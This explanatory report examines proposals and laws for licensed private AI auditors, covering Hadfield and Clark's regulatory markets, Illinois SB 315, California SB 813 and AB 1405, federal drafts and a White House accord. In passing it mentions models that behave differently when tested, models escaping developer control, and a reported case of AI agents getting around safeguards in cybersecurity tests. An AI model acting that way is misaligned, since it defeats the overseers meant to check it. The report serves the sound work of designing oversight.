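# Private auditors and public standards for AI: how a market for AI auditing would work and whether it can be trusted

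## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A market for AI auditing divides the oversight of artificial intelligence among three parties. A government decides what AI systems must achieve or avoid. Government-licensed private organisations check whether particular systems and companies comply. The companies that build or use AI choose and pay one of these organisations. Financial auditing has long worked in a similar way, with private auditors checking a company's accounts against public rules and the company paying them. The idea of doing this for AI dates from 2019, and by the summer of 2026 it was in state law and a bill in the US Congress.

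### One product, from standard to consequence

In *Assessing AI*, a survey of AI oversight for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. An imaginary product helps to distinguish the main terms.

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom an employer should interview. The legislature wants such tools not to discriminate, so a public agency requires them to recommend women at a rate at least 80 percent of the rate for men, and vice versa. (The figure is invented.) The agency's requirement is a *standard*, a written set of criteria or methods for checking a system.

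An accreditation body examines an audit firm's staff, methods and financial ties. If it finds the firm competent and impartial, it grants *accreditation*. The agency can then give the firm a *licence*, the government's permission to do the checking, which some laws call *designation*. A scheme can use accreditation, a licence or both.

The software company hires the firm. The firm runs 20,000 old applications through the tool, half of them from women, and the tool recommends 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. This test is an *evaluation*, a measurement of what the system does. An *audit* is a structured check, by someone other than the party being checked, of whether a system or company meets stated criteria. The firm must therefore also confirm that it tested the version employers use, and that nobody at the company chose applications that would make the tool look good. It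 then compares the result with the standard. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75, so the tool fails. The company retrains the tool, which recommends 36 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men in a second test. The ratio is now 0.90, and the firm issues a *certification*, a formal statement that the tool meets the standard.

Depending on the law, the company may need the certificate to sell the tool, or the certificate may give it some protection if a rejected applicant sues. The agency can take away the audit firm's licence if it later finds that a tool the firm passed recommends women at half the rate of men.

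Auditors can be outsiders to very different degrees. Bogen looks at who decides which systems auditors see, what they may ask, and how much of the answer becomes public.

### Hadfield and Clark's argument

The idea of a market of such firms comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when they first published it and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), they proposed that governments require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they reworked the argument around two shortcomings of existing regulation, which they called the technical deficit and the democratic deficit.

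The technical deficit is that governments do not know enough to write good rules for AI. Drug regulators can draw on centuries of statistics and experiment, and car regulators on long experience of accidents. AI has no comparable science, because a training process produces the software and even its designers cannot reliably predict what it will do. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that most of the knowledge about advanced models sits inside the companies that make them. Researchers can buy a car to crash-test it, but they cannot afford to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). If they test one through its public interface, they cannot tell how often real users send a given prompt or which filters shaped the answer. Governments therefore leave the technical details out of their rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order,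 for example, required developers of the largest models to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, but it did not specify which tests to run.

In practice industry fills the gap, which produces the democratic deficit. Companies write their own policies, or governments turn to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical committees consist mainly of industry experts. *Regulatory Markets*, the published version of Hadfield and Clark's paper (2026), gives the example of the ISO standard for AI management, which requires a company to set and document objectives such as fairness but leaves it to work out the technical detail. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with the steam boiler safety standards that the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed in 1836. No vote was needed then, because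 people agreed that riverboats should not explode. People disagree about how far a hiring tool may favour one group over another, and Hadfield and Clark want institutions that answer to voters to settle it.

Under this proposal, government would set the outcome, and private regulators would work out how to reach it. Each field would have several of these regulators, which would sell their service to companies. A company would have to buy from one of them but could switch. These regulators would do more than an auditor does. They could write detailed requirements, watch a client's systems continuously, collect fines and, in one of the paper's examples, modify the algorithms in a client's self-driving cars.

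The main reason for proposing a market rather than a better-staffed agency is money. Clark and Hadfield pointed out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. If companies had to buy oversight, investors would have a reason to fund better methods of it, and safety researchers at AI companies would have a reason to leave and start their own firms.

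Their worked example was the commercial drone. An attacker can make an AI model misread an image by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. In a well-known demonstration, a model classified a picture as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, then classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. A government might set a maximum success rate for such attacks on drones in use. Private regulators would develop the defences and the tests, and might keep some attacks secret from their clients. Training a model to resist attacks is expensive and can make it worse at its ordinary tasks, so a regulator that found a cheaper method with less loss of performance would win clients.

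Private regulators in this scheme compete on cost and efficiency. The licence fixes how well they must protect the public, so they are not supposed to compete on that. If the government cannot tell whether a cheap regulator is effective or just lenient, companies will have good reason to prefer a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield accept that without strong oversight, private regulators might compete only by lowering their standards.

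The nearest American precedent for Hadfield's proposal is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. But the Authority has no competitors, so it is little evidence of how the market part of the proposal would work.

Hadfield and Clark also hope that countries could regulate AI without having to agree on common rules in a treaty. They imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one puts cases before panels of ordinary people. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one that is licensed in the markets it wants to enter.

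### Outcomes and procedures

An outcome target specifies a result and lets the company decide how to reach it, while a prescribed procedure specifies the steps. For the hiring tool, a procedure might require the company to delete names and photographs, keep logs and train its staff. An inspector can check all that quickly, yet the software may still give women lower scores because of gaps in employment. The 80 percent rule detects the disparity whatever its cause and lets the company fix it in any way that works. But someone has to choose the measure of bias, and Hadfield notes that the many statistical measures are incompatible with one another. She gives that choice to government because it is political.

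A rule can set a numerical threshold without targeting an outcome. A 2024 Chinese technical standard requires developers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. Hadfield classes this as old-fashioned command-and-control regulation. The state sets the test, and a developer might train a model to pass it without making the model much safer in use.

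For self-driving cars, Hadfield suggests an accident rate below that of human drivers, which anyone with access to the records can check. For biological weapons, her target is that a model should not raise the risk of a non-state group developing one above the risk from existing tools. This is harder to check because there will hopefully never be any cases to count. In Hadfield and Clark's sketch, a government panel of experts would decide whether a red-teaming company's work "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not get such help from a model. The panel would in effect be judging the company's methods, a task the proposal assumes governments do badly. Hadfield replies that government can judge performance more easily than it can work out how to achieve it, and that it would have fewer firms to watch. In the joint paper's illustration, it would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators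 instead of 1,000 companies. Her reply is persuasive for accidents and hiring but weaker for rare catastrophes, where there is little or no performance record to judge.

### Three versions of the proposal

Hadfield and Clark's version requires companies to have a regulator, though they may switch to a different one. Some of its support comes from an institute that Hadfield used to direct, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which held a workshop on the proposal with 33 experts in April 2024. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the experts concluded that governments still needed clearer goals and more expertise, that the market lacked licensing and insurance arrangements, and that someone should run pilot projects. Hadfield and Clark also count Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an ally. He had long wanted to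 leave AI regulation to industry, and in 2024 he called for a market of AI testing companies. Clark is in an unusual position because his company, Anthropic, would have to buy the services he proposes.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House, also proposes using private bodies, but would make certification voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he names Hadfield and Clark's paper among his largest inspirations. He fears that a single government regulator would become a chokepoint, where every profession threatened by AI could lobby to slow AI down. In his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies, which audit each participating developer once a year. In return, developers are protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, but they lose this protection if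 they are reckless or deceitful. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, all of its clients lose the protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

Ball also departs from Hadfield and Clark by having private bodies write and publish the safety standards themselves and by denying the commission broad power to make rules. Lawmakers might add measurable targets later, once they have data on harms. His plan therefore addresses the technical deficit but leaves much of the democratic deficit unresolved.

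The main organisation behind the voluntary approach is Fathom, an American nonprofit that says it takes money from philanthropists but not corporations. It calls the private bodies *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs. In Fathom's model, governments do set the outcomes, and the legal reward can be smaller than in Ball's. A court might presume that a certified company had complied with the law until the other side proved otherwise. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for sponsors in several states after a California bill it had backed failed to advance. It also reported that Ball, by then a fellow at Fathom, had helped devise the idea.

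Compulsory compliance audits are the simplest arrangement and the closest to financial auditing. A law places duties directly on the developer, and an outside firm checks whether the developer has carried them out. One such duty may be to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, the company's own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor does not set the rules, so a company with a weak plan can follow it faithfully, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI's position seems closest to this version. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a 2026 OpenAI blueprint in which developers would hire their own auditors, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would set the method of auditing but not the level of safety. Fathom objects that a verifier should test the product and not just audit the paperwork. Fathom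 is describing a rival's plan, so its account calls for some caution.

These positions were shifting by mid-2026. In June, Anthropic called for qualified independent evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding, and for a government power to block models that the evaluators find unacceptably risky. That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law under which licensed IVOs would oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. They followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed as a plan for a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Fathom has changed its own position and now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

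### Two conditions

All three versions depend on the auditor being able to detect failure. For the hiring tool, this takes data and some arithmetic. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, or that might behave differently when it is being tested, it may take methods that do not exist yet. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this, and they expect the market to pay for inventing those methods.

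The auditor must also gain more from reporting a failure than from hiding it. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports honestly may lose a client. Hadfield proposes that government revoke the licence of any auditor it finds has failed in its task, which would take away all the auditor's clients at once. Government can carry out this threat because other licensed firms can take over those clients.

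How strong that threat has to be depends on how many clients the auditor has. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and a client leaves if the auditor reports a failure. Reporting then costs one fee. Hiding the failure costs nothing if it stays hidden, and *n* fees if the government finds out and revokes the licence. If the chance of losing the licence is *p*, hiding costs *p* × *n* fees on average, so honesty is more profitable only when *p* is greater than 1/*n*. That threshold is 2 percent for an auditor with fifty clients and about 33 percent for one with three. The calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits and conscience, which favour honesty, and the hope of winning new clients by being lenient, which favours hiding failures.

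Frontier AI is close to the three-client case. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and only a few companies build models at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark warn that a field with two or three developers could hardly sustain competing regulators. If it did, each regulator would have so few clients that the government would need to catch a large share of concealed failures, and frontier AI is the field where the government is least able to measure them.

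## Which governments have adopted it, and in what form?

As of early December 2026, several American governments have adopted parts of the proposal, but none has adopted all of it. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but it does not license the auditors. California will officially recognise qualified auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Two members of Congress have drafted a bill that would do both. Six companies have promised at the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord with no penalties.

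Governments outside the United States also require outside checks on some AI. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives the European Union and Vietnam as examples. The European Union requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk AI systems and independent audits of the largest online platforms, and Vietnam requires audits and independent tests of high-risk systems before deployment. The laws and bills that use the name IVO are American.

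### Illinois: a compulsory yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws that make large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further than either by adding an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It did so even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers.

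The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing that the company uses for later fine-tuning counts towards the operations total. A start-up with a model of that size but little revenue needs no auditor, but it must still publish basic facts about the model when releasing it.

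The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The agency will publish a list of companies that have filed, so auditors can see how many potential clients they have about a year before audits begin.

The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. From the same date, the large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable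 and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Act limits the compliance audit to its section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reports critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering all of the developer's duties under the Act.

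Suppose a developer's framework promises that a senior safety executive will review the results of biological-weapons tests before the company releases any model. In March 2028, the company releases a model while the tests are still running. The auditor who arrives later that year is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

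The auditor compares the release date with the test records and finds the breach. Its report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe each material deviation, the company's reasons for it and any recommended improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

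The report then goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and to send the redacted copy to the agency and the state attorney general. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions, so the audited company initially decides how much of the report its regulator sees.

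The attorney general could sue over the March release, because a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for one the size of Google it is trivial. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and the company can keep selling the model. The company may worry more about publicity and other lawsuits than about the fine. Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in litigation, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to their audits.

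Illinois has adopted the compliance audit, the simplest of the three versions of the proposal. In this kind of audit, if a developer sets its threshold for a dangerous capability so high that no model would ever reach it, the auditor might have nothing to report.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not identify them. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

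No public body approves the auditors, and the Act's fines apply to developers. An auditor that overlooked the March release would have no licence to lose, so Illinois lacks the threat that Hadfield's argument relies on. The ban on fees that depend on results removes the crudest form of pressure on auditors, but a developer that dislikes its report can still choose a different auditor the following year.

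Illinois legislators also prepared for Congress to act. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements, including independent audits, are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead, but failing to meet them violates the Illinois Act.

### California: recognised auditors, but no duty to hire them

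California governor Gavin Newsom signed two companion laws on 9 September 2026. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the better known one, SB 813, and Fathom sponsored it. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a Senate committee shelved the bill in May 2025. McNerney revived it in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August. Amendments removed the first version's liability shield and, in the bill's last weeks, a state commission that would have written safety standards.

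GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces what remained of the law, which defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the measurements and methods to use. The agency must develop application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO by 1 January 2028. SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, so California may still have no IVOs when that deadline arrives.

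An applicant has to show that it is qualified and submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it intends to use. Private bodies would therefore propose ways of testing AI and a public agency would judge them, much as Hadfield and Clark suggested. But SB 813 does not give the agency a level of safety that the methods must secure. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether the applicant:

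- can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it and no control by it over the conclusions.

The company can pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates". As in Illinois, neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

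When it writes the procedures for removal, the agency must consider six grounds, all concerning the IVO's own conduct: failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Harm caused by a system that the IVO assessed favourably is not a listed ground, though the agency might treat the mistaken assessment as a sign of incompetence. Hadfield's version of the threat is stricter because it depends on outcomes.

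The agency would also have little information about outcomes. Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the Legislature, but only on its standards and methods, changes in its governance and funding that affect its independence, and changes to its application. SB 813 does not require it to report what its audits found, so the Legislature might not learn how many AI systems failed.

SB 813 also states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The remaining legal benefit of doing so is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

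The companion law, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors. Both laws concern the "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the Legislature's official digest of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An IVO is therefore meant to be a specially recognised member of a larger profession. A firm that only tests what a model can do, without checking a company's compliance, would probably not need to register.

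Registered auditors will pay an annual fee and show their registration number in their advertising. The agency will publish information about them, and the public will be able to report misconduct. After each audit, the auditor must give its client a report with a signed and dated statement that the auditor complied with the law. An auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law exempts licensed accountants from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

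One protection appears to have weakened during the bill's passage. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job while taking part in the audit, along with the general rule about relationships that impair independence. An auditor who hopes to join a client after the audit has a reason to be lenient during it.

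California has thus begun to regulate an AI auditing profession before creating much legal demand for its work. The state had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzed the bill as it stood in July. Technology trade associations opposed the bill and AI safety groups supported it. After Newsom signed it, the software trade group BSA objected that national and international standards were still developing and that a separate California regime would add fragmentation, as MLex (2026) reported. SB 813 partly answers that objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits prepared for other purposes if they meet its requirements.

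OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the two California bills and the Illinois one, though they would prefer a federal law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that federal policymakers could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, and that California could help establish those rules in the meantime.

Some of the missing demand could come from Illinois, where a developer that needs an auditor could hire a California IVO and cite its designation as evidence of competence. But Illinois begins to require audits on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before the deadline for California's registry, so firms that no state has vetted will probably conduct the first Illinois audits.

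### Virginia and Connecticut

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs) and recommend a law that puts either an existing agency or a new one in charge. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI audits, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). MLex lists Connecticut and Virginia among the states that have set up working groups and pilot programmes to evaluate auditing and independent verification.

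More states may follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The reporter linked the interest in audits to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents got around safeguards during cybersecurity tests and reached outside computer systems.

### The bills in Congress

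The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of 2 June 2026, is the federal proposal closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and would require every large frontier developer to hire one. The size thresholds are the same as in Illinois. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with further audits every six months and monitoring in between.

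To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan explaining how it would judge a developer's safeguards, check compliance with the law, prescribe corrections and keep its methods up to date. The Center's director could approve the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was good enough to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The California law does not specify an outcome of this kind. Safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

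A simple reading of this test is to multiply each possible loss by its probability. In an invented example, a model should bring $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one for an event that has never happened. Two IVOs could therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose between them. The director would have to prevent this by examining the IVOs' methods before licensing them. The draft allows for expert panels to advise on each kind of risk.

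An IVO would also do more than an Illinois auditor, judging whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. Illinois gives the auditor access to "materials", while the draft adds personnel and systems and would require the IVO to disclose any important limit on its access. The IVO would send its report straight to the director, who could demand the unredacted version and the supporting evidence. The developer would send a response within 30 days of the audit, with a signed opinion from the IVO on whether the actions the developer had taken or planned were adequate.

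Obernolte and Trahan also proposed that if an IVO learned between audits that a model it had found acceptable no longer was, it would have seven days to tell the director. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and within 21 days of the IVO's report the developer would have to tell the IVO in writing what it had done. If a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the US attorney general within seven days.

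It is less clear what the developer would have to do about a bad report. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, withholding the post-audit report or misrepresenting the facts in it. The list does not include rejecting a recommended correction. The director could order extra audits and write rules about when corrections are compulsory, so the developer's obligations would depend largely on regulations that do not exist yet. The audit provisions do not expressly give anyone the power to block a model's release.

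The sanctions against a poor auditor are clearer. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Hadfield proposes a very similar threat. But the draft would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over any catastrophe involving a model they had audited. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might persuade firms to enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but it would make loss of the licence almost the only legal penalty for carelessness or leniency, in a market with very few clients.

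The public would learn less than in Illinois. The draft exempts the audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the Center would publish only periodic summaries of combined findings. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.

The federal draft authorises $100 million a year for the Center for three years, and its audit requirement would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. With the first audit due after one year, each developer might go through about four. That may be enough to test the idea. But Hadfield and Clark expect investors to pay for better methods, and a requirement that could lapse so soon gives investors little reason to start an auditing firm.

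For the same three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". They could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, and enforce laws of general application. The Illinois Act covers both development and deployment, so the courts might have to decide how much of it the state could still enforce.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also requires audits of frontier developers. MLex reported that it would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about frontier risks, third-party audits or incident reporting. That wording applies much more directly to laws like the one in Illinois. California's two laws seem less exposed because they impose duties on auditors and a state agency. By 10 September the FRONTIER Act had not advanced.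 Meanwhile, critics complained that the Trump administration was withholding the details of a voluntary assessment scheme it had promised in a June executive order.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the administration announced another executive order and an accord with industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president stressed that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

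The accord has four layers of control. Technical controls limit what the models can do, an internal team and an external auditor each monitor the models' safety, and an independent board committee reviews whether the company is keeping its promises. At first none had a deadline, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

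*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

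Monitoring model safety sounds like a broader job than an Illinois compliance audit, but each company adopts its own internal standards. It has a month longer to do so than to hire its auditor, so an auditor who starts work on 31 December may find little written down to audit against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing the dates. The Jerusalem Post's report names no auditors.

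The accord could still affect the market by creating the first clients. Several signatories will probably have to be audited in Illinois in 2028, and Levi and colleagues had already suggested that developers try a practice audit before the law requires one. Audit firms that take on this work now will gain a year's experience and a relationship with the client, which newcomers may find hard to compete with. By the time audits become compulsory, developers will also know which auditors they find easy to work with.

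The table compares the main measures. The row for the accord reflects the commitments announced in December.

| Measure | Compulsory or voluntary? | Who licenses the auditor? | Who pays? | What is published? | What follows a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory each year from 2028 for large frontier developers | Nobody | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general may sue over violations: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each |
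| California SB 813 | Voluntary | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | The agency's criteria; IVOs report their methods to the state, but not their findings | No set consequence for the company |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029; the law does not itself order audits | The same agency registers auditors | Auditors pay a registration fee | Information about each auditor | No set consequence for the company; an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |
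| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Compulsory twice a year for large frontier developers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer hires the IVO; the Center may charge both of them fees | Summaries of combined findings | The developer must respond; the director may order more audits or refer the case for enforcement |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | The company hires the auditor | No commitment to publish | No penalty |

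## Who would write the standards?

Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and under the White House accord each company adopts its own. Auditors need more definite standards to check against. Governments have long shared the job of writing standards with private bodies, and the arrangements differ mainly in who drafts the standards and who has final authority over them.

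### Dividing the work

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only the outcomes that products must achieve, called "essential requirements", and left the technical details to private experts at standards bodies. Under the law on toys, for example, toys for small children must not have parts a child could choke on. The matching standard describes a small cylinder, and any loose part that fits inside it fails. The European Commission explained this general approach in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

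In American accounting, a private body drafts the rules and government adopts them. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over the accounts of listed companies in the 1930s, but since 1973 the SEC has recognised the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit. After the Enron scandal, Congress set legal conditions for this recognition. Most of the private body's trustees must have had no ties to an audit firm for two years, and listed companies must pay a compulsory fee to fund it, so that it does not depend on their donations. The SEC can still overrule the board.

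The SEC in effect accepts the board's standards in advance. But states that adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes, usually adopt one edition at a time. Accepting standards in advance would suit a technology that changes every few months, but a bad standard would take effect unless the government noticed it and stepped in.

California uses a mixed commission for workplace safety. The governor appoints the seven members of the state's standards board from management, labour, occupational health, occupational safety and the general public. The board adopts rules after public notice and comment, and a separate state agency enforces them.

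All these arrangements are easier to run when people can agree on the outcome they want before anyone chooses the test, as they can agree that toddlers should not choke. With AI, choosing the test often means defining the outcome. If a law says that a model must not give terrorists significant help with a biological weapon, "significant" will in practice mean whatever the chosen test measures. The experts who write that test therefore make part of the political decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep for government.

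### What the existing AI standards can show

The ISO standard that Hadfield and Clark used as an example is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It is a *management-system standard*, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. To meet it, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier can then confirm that the company has these processes and follows them.

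Suppose the maker of the hiring tool sells it in a state with no 80 percent rule. The company sets an objective of recommending women at 60 percent or more of the men's rate, tests the tool every quarter and has senior managers review the results. The tool scores 65 percent, so the company has met its objective and can earn its certificate. A rival that aimed for 90 percent and scored 88 would have to explain its shortfall. Similarly, a certificate for a frontier developer would show that it has a process for deciding which dangers to test for, but not that its model passed any particular test. The standard still helps auditors, who have little to check when a company keeps no records.

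The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in how they define "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. The ISO standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the company's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

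The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system will be used and whom it could hurt), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it. Two auditors could both follow it, choose different tests and disagree about the same model.

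The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by four senators from both parties, would build on this approach. A centre at NIST would help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI, which they could then take to private standards bodies. It would also catalogue existing metrics and evaluations and test whether they work. This would be useful whoever ends up writing the standards, because adopting a test as a standard doesn't make it better at detecting danger.

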